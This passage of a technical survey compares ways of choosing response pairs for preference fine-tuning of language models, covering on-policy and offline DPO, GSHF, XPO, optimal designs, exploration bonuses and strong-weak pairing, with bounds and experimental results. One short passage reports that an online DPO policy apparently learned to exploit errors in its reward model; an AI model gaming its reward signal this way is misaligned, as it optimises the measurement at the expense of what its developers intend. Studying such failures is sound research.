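$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A}{n}\, C(r_k), \qquad A = \frac{52\, e^{4\beta R}\, d}{\lambda \beta^2}\, \ln\frac{9 \beta R n}{\delta}.$$

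Here $\lambda$ is a lower bound on the variance of any unit-length combination of features under the optimal policy, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The batch must also be large enough that $r_{k+1}$ is at most $R$ and at most $1/(2\beta)$.

For example, suppose that $C(r)$ grows exponentially from 1 at $r = 0$ to 1,000 at $r = 5$, and that the batches are just large enough for the first round to halve the distance. With $A$ held constant, the guaranteed distance falls from 5 to 2.5, 0.44, 0.11 and 0.085 over four rounds. It settles near 0.084, because by then coverage is almost perfect and only the batch size limits the precision. If all four batches came from the reference model instead, the same bound would guarantee only a distance of 1.25, and guaranteeing 0.085 would take more than 800 batches.

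The convergence theorem turns this recursion into a guarantee for the policy $\hat\pi_K$, with weights $\hat\theta_K$, after $K$ rounds. If each batch contains at least on the order of $C$ labels, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_K \,\|\, \pi^*) \;\le\; \|\hat\theta_K - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \max\!\Big(\frac{e^2}{\beta^2}\,\xi_n,\; R^2 \eta^{2K}\Big).$$

The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the distance shrinks in each round, and a smaller $\eta$ requires larger batches. The quantity $\xi_n$ falls as $1/n$, apart from a logarithm. With $\beta$ about $1/R$, the first term is on the order of $R^2/n$ and no longer contains $C$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds and, again up to logarithms, a total of

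$$\max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

labels, compared with at least $C/\varepsilon^2$ offline.

If $C = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $R = 5$, and we ignore constants and hidden logarithms, offline learning needs $1{,}000/0.01 = 100{,}000$ labels. On-policy learning needs the larger of 2,500 and $1{,}000 \times \ln 50 \approx 3{,}900$, so about 4,000. The saving is somewhat smaller if every batch has the same size, because each batch must then contain 2,500 labels to reach the final precision, and 3.9 rounds of 2,500 make about 9,800. This difference falls within the logarithmic factors that the formula omits. Kim and colleagues also show that, if $C(r)$ grows faster than $r^2$, starting with a large batch, shrinking the next ones, and finishing with another large batch avoids the need for extra labels. They suggest that real projects may likewise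 benefit from more samples early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters.

These figures illustrate only how the two requirements scale, not how many labels a real project would need. The factor $52\,e^{4\beta R}$ alone is about 2,800 when $\beta = 1/R$, so the theorem guarantees success only with far more than 4,000 labels. The theorem also makes the same assumptions about features and labels as the offline bound. If the labeller is biased, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences.

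### Fresh pairs against reused pairs

Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and labelled the pairs with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. In the on-policy runs, the current model wrote two new summaries of every post in each of five rounds. In the comparison runs, DPO made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy models gained substantially in reward and win rate over the starting model, as judged by GPT-5 mini. The models that reused the first pairs stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

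A second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and general chat prompts. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. The rates are corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0% |
| DPO, three passes over fixed pairs | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
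| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

Results on tests of general ability were mixed. After three rounds, on-policy DPO was slightly ahead on school mathematics, while DPO on fixed pairs led by more than one point on science questions and on a test of truthfulness.

Both experiments support refreshing the pairs, but neither measures how many labels this saves. In the summary experiment, five on-policy rounds involved about as much training as five passes over one batch but used five times as many labels, so some of the gain may come from the additional labels.

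### Explanations for the gap between online and offline training

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, avoided this imbalance by giving both methods the same labels to start from. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters labeled the pairs in four public datasets. The offline method trained a policy directly on these pairs. The online method first fitted a smaller preference model to them, then used it to judge fresh pairs from the current policy. Both policies trained with the IPO loss, a relative of DPO that uses squared error. The online policies generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and they reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, even though the researchers tuned the offline method more extensively.

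One possible explanation was that online training simply sees a wider range of responses. To test it, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on the shuffled set. This policy saw exactly the same pairs as the online one but did little better than ordinary offline training. The exception was a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so pairs can be slightly out of date and still be useful. (Tang and colleagues call the range of responses "data coverage", which is different from the coefficient $C$.)

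Tang and colleagues also checked whether the offline data were too poor. They used the final online policy to generate new response pairs, labelled them with the golden model, and trained a policy on them with the offline method. The resulting policy was only slightly better than the starting model and much worse than the policy that generated the data. Existing theory predicts that it should have been one step better than the policy that generated the data. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data.

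Tang and colleagues doubt that the judge's accuracy explains the gap between online and offline training. A separate preference model ranks pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size does through its implicit rewards, which could give online training better guidance. But among offline policies, those that ranked pairs more accurately did not write better responses. The online policies won more often even though they ranked fewer than half of the original pairs correctly.

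Online training still beat offline training on two of three datasets with a loss that simply trained the policies to imitate the winner of each pair. With this loss, however, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as the online ones, so the range of responses may matter more for imitation than for learning from the contrast between two responses. Increasing the policy size to as much as 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly.

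Data close to the starting model did help offline training. Pairs with at least one response from that model worked better than pairs from two later policies, even when the later policies differed clearly in quality. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on pairs that include the starting model's responses resembles the first stage of online training.

The shuffling experiment is hard to explain with Kim and colleagues' theory alone. In their linear setting, training minimises the loss completely, so the order of the pairs in a fixed dataset cannot matter, and the shuffled pairs should be highly informative. But a neural network trains for a limited number of steps, and its features change during training. The result suggests that a pair is most useful while the model is still likely to write similar responses.

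Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when on-policy sampling helps, but did not try to rule out rival explanations. They proposed that this depends on how far the best responses are from those the reference model usually gives. They tested this with artificial rewards based on response length. One favoured the shortest possible responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, and the other favoured responses close to the average length in the data, which it wrote often.

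They trained with PPO and varied the number of responses the model wrote before each refresh, from 64 to 256. With a larger batch, later updates use older responses. Small, fresh batches led to faster learning when the reward favoured very short responses, but made almost no difference when it favoured the usual length. The advantage was largest when the researchers also skewed the preference data so that it no longer resembled the reference model's output. This pattern fits the theory of Kim and colleagues, in which $C$ is small if the reference model already often gives the best responses, leaving little for fresh pairs to improve.

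Tajwar and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of on-policy sampling came from lowering the probability of bad responses, which PPO does and plain imitation does not. DPO lowers it even with fixed data, and this helped when good responses were rare. But combining DPO with on-policy sampling worked better still, so the two effects are at least partly separate. They also found that responses can be reused for more than one update. PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, apparently because it limits the influence of responses that the current model has become unlikely to give. A method that imitates the best of several responses improved with two updates but got worse with heavy reuse.

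### When on-policy pairs do not help

Later work shows that the advantage also depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds. Each round used either an existing dataset of responses from other models or the model's own responses, and the same preference model labelled both kinds of pairs. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points. The second-round figures are for models trained on the existing dataset in the first round.

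| Model | First round: existing dataset | First round: own responses | Second round: existing dataset | Second round: own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

Llama-3 gained more from its own responses than from the existing dataset throughout. Zephyr gained more from the existing dataset at first, then more from its own responses. Sun and colleagues infer that training has two stages, with the model needing diverse responses in the first and high-quality ones in the second. The results for Phi-2 are weak evidence for this because its win rate never rose above 6.5% and the differences are small.

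Differences in coverage may also explain the Zephyr result. Before preference training, Zephyr won only 8% of comparisons, while the dataset included responses from much stronger models. Those responses may have been closer to what the best policy would write than anything Zephyr was likely to produce. After a round of training on the dataset, Zephyr's own responses became more useful. On this view, on-policy sampling is a good choice only once the current model has better coverage than the alternative source.

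The benefit of training on the model's own responses also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) kept the DPO loss the same and changed only the source of the pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pairs of the model's own responses gave higher win rates than pairs from other models on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0 points), but lower win rates on creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3 points). Over all prompts, the win rates were nearly equal, at 27.3% for the model's own responses and 27.9% for the others. Answer length did not explain the pattern.

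Evidence from 2026 is modestly more favourable to the model's own responses. In *CROCO* (2026), Zhang, Basirat and Elliott applied DPO to multilingual models. For each prompt, the model wrote 64 responses, and a reward model paired a strong one with a much weaker one. EuroLLM-9B, trained on its own responses, improved on its starting score in 10 of 14 combinations of language and training method, by up to 3.6 points. When it was trained instead on responses from aya-3B, a smaller model, its score rose by at most 1.7 points and often barely changed or fell.

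Zhang and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the responses come from the model itself, not how good they are. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the replacement model was also smaller and may have written worse responses. They didn't test a stronger outside source. When they trained on all languages together, the replacement model's responses produced better results in Danish and Italian than the model's own.

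These comparisons use "on-policy" loosely. Li and Khashabi, and Zhang and colleagues in their main experiments, had the starting model write all the responses before training began, so in this report's terms the pairs come from the reference model. The results support using responses close to the model's own, but they do not test whether refreshing those responses during training helps. Zhang and colleagues tested this in one small experiment on Danish tasks. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score, while DPO on fixed pairs gained about 0.6. They suspect that the online policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model, but they call the result only suggestive.

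In a related result, Tang and colleagues found that their smaller preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the preference model's training data. The usefulness of a new pair depends on the accuracy of its label, and an automatic judge may be least reliable on the new responses that on-policy sampling produces.

### Answers that barely vary or never appear

Even with a perfect labeller, on-policy sampling wastes labels when the model keeps giving the same answer, as the reference model does in the egg example. This matters little if the common answer is the better one, since the policy may already be close to optimal. If the common answer is worse, training corrects it more slowly because few pairs provide a useful comparison.

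Long responses are rarely identical, but they can be similar enough to cause the same problem. Li and Khashabi cite reports that a model's responses to a prompt usually share an opening, and suggest that responses from other models may help by adding variety. Training can make the responses even more alike, because it concentrates probability on those that were preferred in earlier comparisons.

A good response that the model never gives is a harder problem, because no labeller sees it. A response with a probability of 0.1% needs about 1,500 pairs for that prompt to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a probability of one in a million needs about 1.5 million. Labels on other responses may still raise its probability if they share features with it. Otherwise, those labels give the current model no information about the missing response that the reference model lacked.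 Kim and colleagues cite proofs that, in the worst case, any learner that starts by sampling from the reference model needs roughly $C$ labels for the initial search for a good policy.

Kim and colleagues propose to shorten the search by drawing only half of the pairs from the current model. The other half come from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, which they compute before training so that the responses differ in every direction of the feature space. In the linear setting, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels is on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on $C$. Computing the fixed distribution requires known features and an optimisation over all possible responses to every prompt, which is feasible for a short list of answers but not for all the texts a language model could write.

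## One response from the current model and one from another source

One can draw the first response from the current model and the second from a fixed source, usually the reference model. With the reference model, the sampling distribution is $\mu(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)$.

The fixed source gives all comparisons a common baseline. The current model's win rate against the reference model rises as the current model improves, whereas if both responses come from the current model, the first wins half the time on average, however good the model is. A baseline also makes it possible to estimate preferences between responses that no labeller compared. If one response beats the baseline response 73% of the time and a later one beats it 95% of the time, then under Bradley-Terry their rewards are about 1 and 3 higher than the baseline response's, and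 the later response should beat the earlier one 88% of the time.

A baseline can also help training recover from mistakes. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, the second answer has a reward higher by 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. There is a 16% chance that the worse answer wins two of the first three comparisons between them. DPO then fits the 2-to-1 odds with an implicit reward gap of 0.69, and the policy gives the worse answer 1,024 times as often as the better one. If both responses come from this policy, only about one pair in 500 compares the two answers. If the second response comes from the reference model, half of the pairs do so. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that drawing both responses from the current model can cause such failures when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference model has good coverage.

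The baseline becomes less useful as the model improves. Once the current model's responses nearly always win, each label carries little information, and labellers rarely compare two good responses.

### GSHF and its hybrid option

In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) proposed GSHF (Gibbs sampling from human feedback), which collects labels in rounds. The first response in each pair comes from the policy that looks best given all labels so far. The second comes from a policy chosen only for the information it provides, even if its responses are poor.

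In the hybrid option, training starts from an existing labelled dataset, and the second response always comes from the reference model. For rewards that are linear in known features, the guarantee requires the dataset to cover only one direction, the difference between the average features of the optimal policy's responses and the average features of the reference model's responses. The new pairs improve coverage in this direction because the first response becomes more like the optimal policy's while the second still comes from the reference model.

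If no dataset with good coverage exists, GSHF has to explore. Let $\phi(x,\pi)$ be the average features of a policy's responses to a prompt, and let $\Sigma_t$ add up $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ over past pairs, up to scaling and a small multiple of the identity matrix. In round $t$, with $\pi_t$ as the first policy, the second policy is the $\pi'$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \big\|\phi(x_i,\pi') - \phi(x_i,\pi_t)\big\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}, \qquad \|v\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} v}.$$

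This quantity is large when the policies differ in ways that past pairs rarely did. If the entry of $\Sigma_t$ for one feature is 100 and for another is 1, a difference of the same size counts ten times as much in the second feature. A constraint keeps $\pi'$ from moving too far from $\pi_t$ by requiring $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them to be at most a constant times the uncertainty $\pi'$ explores. With high probability, the optimal policy satisfies this constraint in every round.

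Each comparison in a poorly covered direction reduces the uncertainty there, so large uncertainties can occur only about $d$ times, where $d$ is the number of features. Xiong and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, about $d$ rounds of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels are enough for one of the policies to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of $J$. This guarantee does not contain the coverage coefficient $C$, unlike the one for pure on-policy sampling.

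The rule is hard to apply to a neural network because there is no simple formula for this uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest substitutes for the second policy, such as a model from a different stage of training, the same model sampled at another temperature, or the best of several responses.

The hybrid option was tested on a model with 3 billion parameters, using a reward model as the simulated labeller. Offline DPO and the hybrid run each used 77,000 labelled pairs, but the hybrid run started with 25,000 and collected the other 52,000 over three rounds. The hybrid run reached an average reward of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO. On prompts from a different dataset, the averages were 2.46 and 1.71.

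Much of this gain may not depend on the new pairs. A stepwise version of Liu and colleagues' filtering method reached 2.59 using only the offline labels. The main comparison also had no run where both responses came from the current model, so it does not isolate the benefit of the baseline.

### XPO and optimism in the loss

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, also compares a response from the current model with one from the reference model, but it explores by changing the loss. Each round minimises

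$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

over all pairs so far, where $y'_i$ is the reference model's response in pair $i$, whether it won or lost. The second sum is the usual DPO loss. The first lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, with a strength set by $\alpha$. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must gain, including ones that no labeller has seen.

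In the egg example, the reference model gives the better answer 0.1% of the time, so there is an 82% chance that the answer never appears in the first 100 pairs. If it doesn't appear, minimising the DPO loss doesn't require changing its probability. XPO's extra term lowers the probability of "Cooking times vary", and no label counteracts this. If training minimises the loss fully, the policy shifts probability to the six-minute answer as far as the policy class allows. In the next round, almost every pair compares the six-minute answer with "Cooking times vary".

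The labels push the new answer's probability back down if it is worse, but if it is better, XPO somewhat overestimates how often it wins. Once most pairs compare the two answers, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the fitted win probability exceeds the observed one by about $\alpha/\beta$ times the probability of the new answer. With $\alpha/\beta = 0.1$, XPO would estimate a true win rate of 73% as 83%. In the theory, $\alpha/\beta$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so this bias disappears.

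This is an example of optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning. The learner acts on the most favourable view consistent with the data, and either receives a high reward or learns that the view was wrong. Among reward functions that explain the labels about equally well, XPO's extra term favours those that predict the largest improvement over the reference model's average response.

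An exact identity explains both the choice of pairs and the extra term. If $y$ is a response from the current model, $y'$ one from the reference model, and $\Delta$ the difference between them, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\theta) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log \pi^*(y' \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[\Delta r_\theta - \Delta r^*\big].$$

The last average is how much the policy overestimates the reward gap between its own response and the reference model's. Labels on such pairs directly measure this reward gap. The first average is high when the policy gives the reference model's responses more probability than the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would. We don't know $\pi^*$, but it does not depend on $\theta$, so lowering $\log \pi_\theta$ on those responses reduces the first average.

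#### What XPO guarantees

Xie and colleagues first show why exploration may be necessary. They construct a problem with only two responses in which online DPO, collecting one pair per round, has a constant probability of staying at least $1/8$ below the best $J$ for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. This is about 134,000 rounds when $\beta = 0.01$, but only six when $\beta = 0.05$. Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for $\beta$, so the result matters mainly near the bottom of that range. Xie and colleagues describe the result as a limit on any learner that starts from the reference model, but their proof covers only forms of DPO without exploration.

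XPO's guarantee replaces coverage by the reference model with coverability,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \inf_{\nu}\; \sup_{\pi,\,x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\nu(y \mid x)},$$

which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution $\nu$ could cover every policy in the class. In the egg example, a distribution that gives each answer half the time shows that $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, whereas the largest density ratio between the optimal policy and the reference model is 957. XPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best $J$ after on the order of $C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi| / \varepsilon^2$ labels, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the range of rewards. Compared with on-policy DPO, it avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$.

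The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry labels, bounded rewards, a policy class that contains the optimal policy, and a limit on how far any policy's log-probabilities can differ from the reference model's. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a generally non-convex loss, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks. The number of labels contains a factor of $e^{4R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of rewards. This factor is about 55 for a range of 1 and 163,000 for a range of 3.

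The exponential factor arises because labels provide little information about the size of large reward gaps. A response whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.75% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 8 wins 99.97%, so telling these gaps apart takes a huge number of labels. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) bases the exploration bonus on the probability of winning against a second sampler instead of on rewards, which makes the two gaps almost equivalent.

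#### The 2024 experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the extra term on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using three rounds of pairs labelled by a preference model. The comparison run was the same except that $\alpha = 0$.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Iterative DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 9.1% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 9.4% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
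| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5% | 72.9% | 76.0% |

After the first round, XPO was slightly behind on all three benchmarks. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating the training with a different random seed can change the chat win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's final lead of about 2 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the optimism term. It provides no evidence about the source of the second response, which was the same in both runs.

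### Fixed pairs from an optimal design

The two-round scheme of Kim and colleagues also combines the current model with a fixed source, but both responses in a pair come from the same one. Half of the pairs come from the current model and half from the fixed source, which is a precomputed distribution. They choose this distribution by G-optimal design, a principle that goes back to early twentieth-century work on the statistics of experiments.

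For a single prompt, suppose we draw both responses of each pair from a distribution $\pi$. After $n$ comparisons, the variance of the estimated reward of a response $y$, relative to the average response, is roughly proportional to $u(y)/n$, where

$$u(y) = (\phi(y) - \bar\phi)^\top\, \mathbb{V}(\pi)^{-1} (\phi(y) - \bar\phi).$$

Here $\bar\phi$ and $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ are the mean and covariance of the features under $\pi$, and we ignore differences in label variance. A G-optimal design is the $\pi$ that minimizes the largest $u(y)$.

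Suppose each answer about the egg has two features: how exactly it states the cooking time and how fully it explains cooling. The table compares the uncertainty $u$ under the optimal design with the uncertainty when a model nearly always gives the vague answer.

| Answer | Features | Model: share | Model: $u$ | Design: share | Design: $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | (0, 0) | 98% | 0.02 | 1/3 | 2 |
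| Exact time only | (1, 0) | 1% | 99 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Cooling only | (0, 1) | 1% | 99 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Half of each | (½, ½) | 0% | 49 | 0 | 0.5 |

The design reduces the largest uncertainty from 99 to 2, so it needs about one fiftieth as many labels for the same worst-case precision. It never uses the fourth answer, whose reward can be calculated from the rewards of the other three. In general, the largest uncertainty can be reduced to the number of features $d$ but no lower, however many responses there are. This is why the design does not depend on which responses the reference model often produces.

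With many prompts, one must also decide how often to use each. Kim and colleagues first compute a design for each prompt. They then compute a second design over all combinations of prompt and response, with the features centred on each prompt's design, and keep only its prompt frequencies. They call the result a preferential G-optimal design. They prove that its largest uncertainty is at most $d^2$, and leave open whether a better choice of prompts could reduce this to the order of $d$.

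The designed pairs in the first round limit the error for every response, so the resulting policy has good coverage of the optimal one. In the second round, labels on pairs sampled from this policy give precise reward estimates for the responses that the optimal policy would give. The guarantee of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels per round, up to constants and logarithms, assumes that $\beta$ is about $1/R$ and $\varepsilon$ is at most about $1/d$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of $(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top\phi$ over the optimal policy's responses to the same prompt. With $d = 10$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 25,000 labels per round, whether $C$ is 10 or a million, while pure on-policy sampling needs more labels as $C$ grows. GSHF's exploration rule also avoids the dependence on $C$, but it takes about $d$ rounds and requires computing a new exploration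 policy after each one.

Computing the design is impractical for a language model because standard algorithms improve it step by step, and each step requires a search for the response with the largest uncertainty. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the search would have to cover them for every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid solving a separate problem for each prompt. The design also tends to select responses with extreme features, which may well be gibberish that a labeller cannot meaningfully compare. One could restrict the search to responses that a model has already written, but this would limit the design to what the model is likely to produce. The language-model experiments that Kim and colleagues highlight concern on-policy DPO and reward distillation, not this sampler.

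### Exploration bonuses on language models

Work since XPO has tried to make exploration practical by adding a bonus to the training objective, and most reported results are favourable. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that several existing bonuses do not encourage exploration. They examine a common type that trains the reward model to raise the maximum achievable value of $J$. With the usual KL penalty, they prove that this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response increases the bonus without changing the predicted comparisons or the policy. With some other penalties, the bonus favours responses that the reference model already gives often.

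The proof does not apply to XPO's loss as written above. XPO's term depends on how much better the best policy is than a fixed baseline, the reference model's average response. Adding a constant to all rewards does not change this difference, so the failure does not occur. The term also meets the condition for optimism that Li and colleagues propose, because it pushes up a response more strongly, relative to others, the less often the reference model gives it. Their own bonus makes the reward depend explicitly on the reference model's probabilities. They report that it generally outperforms iterative training without a bonus, that its best variant beats several earlier bonuses, and that the policy samples more responses that are rare under the reference model.

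Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate the kind of uncertainty that GSHF's exploration rule requires. They average a frozen language model's internal activations over the tokens of a response and compress the result into a shorter list of features. They then estimate a new pair's uncertainty by comparing the difference between its two responses' features with the same differences in past pairs. One response comes from the current model, and the other from a copy of it refreshed at fixed intervals during training. They report consistent gains over strong baselines.

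However, their practical objective does not clearly implement the idea. As printed, it adds a bonus $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y') + b)$ for the copy's response $y'$, where $b$ is the uncertainty of the pair. When the implicit reward is zero, the slope of this bonus is 0.25 for $b = 0$ but 0.045 for $b = 3$. More uncertain pairs therefore have less influence on training, which makes it hard to attribute the gains to exploration.

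The largest reported saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained Gemma models online and guided exploration with a separate reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect one million labels to match a billion offline. The measured tenfold saving compares the whole method with offline training, so it does not separate the contribution of exploration from the benefits of fresh responses and other changes to the training procedure.

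Exploration may also be unnecessary in some settings. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for learners that follow their current best estimate without an exploration bonus. The bounds contain a factor that is exponential in the regularisation parameter, so they are compatible with the problem that Xie and colleagues constructed. The paper notes that such bonuses are often difficult to implement and calls for larger experiments comparing greedy sampling with other methods.

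## Pairs built to differ in quality

Many developers build pairs in which one response is clearly better than the other, whereas exploration methods choose responses for the information they might provide. These developers either generate several responses with one model and pair the best with the worst, or pair a strong model's response with a weaker model's.

### The best and worst of several responses

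The current model generates $N$ responses to a prompt, a scorer scores each one, and the responses with the highest and lowest scores form a best-and-worst pair. Xiong and colleagues use this method in the online option of GSHF, and Dong and colleagues included it in a 2024 recipe for iterative DPO.

The gap in quality between the best and worst of $N$ responses grows with $N$. If the rewards of a model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, two random responses differ by 1.13 on average, while the best and worst of eight differ by 2.85 on average.

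With $N = 8$, the model generates eight responses per pair instead of the two needed for a random pair, and the scorer evaluates all eight. Building 60,000 pairs therefore takes 480,000 generations and 480,000 scorings.

The scorer has to exist before anyone labels a pair, because it picks the best and worst of the eight responses. If people picked them by comparing two responses at a time, they could need ten comparisons, even without making a mistake. The project would then have used ten human labels to choose one pair whose order it already knew. Developers therefore use a reward model fitted to earlier labels, or a language model as a judge. A new project with no labels has to use a scorer built elsewhere.

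If the scorer only selects the pair and people then choose between the responses, DPO still leads to $\pi^*$ in the ideal case. In most experiments, however, the scorer also labels the pair, and the response with the higher score always wins. DPO can match a win probability of 1 only with an infinite gap in implicit reward, so the outcome depends on when training stops. The labels also omit the size of the score difference, so DPO initially pushes two responses apart just as hard when their scores differ by 0.1 as when they differ by 5.

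### A strong model against a weak one

Strong-weak pairing needs no scorer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) generate one response with each of two models of different sizes from the same family, and always treat the larger model's response as the winner. Each pair requires two generations.

The larger model does not always write the better response. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) therefore distinguishes the gap in capability between two models from the gap in quality between their responses in a particular pair. When Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge responses from models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, it preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs.

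A result from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives the policy that DPO learns from such data. Let $\pi_+$ be the strong model and $\pi_-$ the weak one, and suppose they write their responses independently. Given two texts $a$ and $b$, the odds that the strong model wrote $a$ and the weak one wrote $b$, and not the reverse, are

$$\frac{\pi_+(a \mid x)\,\pi_-(b \mid x)}{\pi_+(b \mid x)\,\pi_-(a \mid x)}.$$

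DPO fits these odds, so the implicit reward becomes $\log(\pi_+/\pi_-)$ plus a constant for each prompt, and the policy becomes

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_+(y \mid x)}{\pi_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The policy learns whatever distinguishes the strong model's responses from the weak model's, whether or not that is quality. Suppose the models differ only in that the strong one uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weak one in 40%. Bullet points then double the odds that the strong model wrote an answer, and their absence triples the odds that the weak model did. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the policy's odds of using bullet points by $(2 \times 3)^{10}$, or about 60 million. The trained policy would use them almost always, even though the strong model uses them only 80% of the time.

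Geng and colleagues produced this kind of extrapolation deliberately. They started from a model that wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it instead with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, DPO barely changed the average.

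The same effect can help when the responses differ in quality. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on responses from much smaller models. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and chat.

| Source of pairs (winner over loser) | Winning model's own score | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
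| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 dataset: strong models, GPT-4o as judge | – | 63.0 |

Two weak models can thus teach a stronger one. Geng and colleagues prove that this is possible for a simple linear classifier. Each classifier is a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and its strength is the cosine $\alpha$ of its angle with the correct direction. Training moves the student towards the stronger teacher's direction and away from the weaker teacher's. With the right batch size and number of steps, and in high enough dimensions, the student improves if

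$$(\alpha_+ - \alpha_-)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e,$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine, $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ are the teachers', and $e$ measures how closely the errors in the difference between the teachers match the student's own.

For example, a student with cosine 0.5 classifies 67% of cases correctly, and teachers with cosines 0.3 and 0.1 classify 60% and 53% correctly. The left side is then 0.15. If all the errors point in random directions and $d = 10{,}000$, the right side is typically about 0.006 in size, so the weaker teachers improve the student. But language models learn from similar data and may well share errors, which would make the right side much larger.

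### How far apart the responses should be

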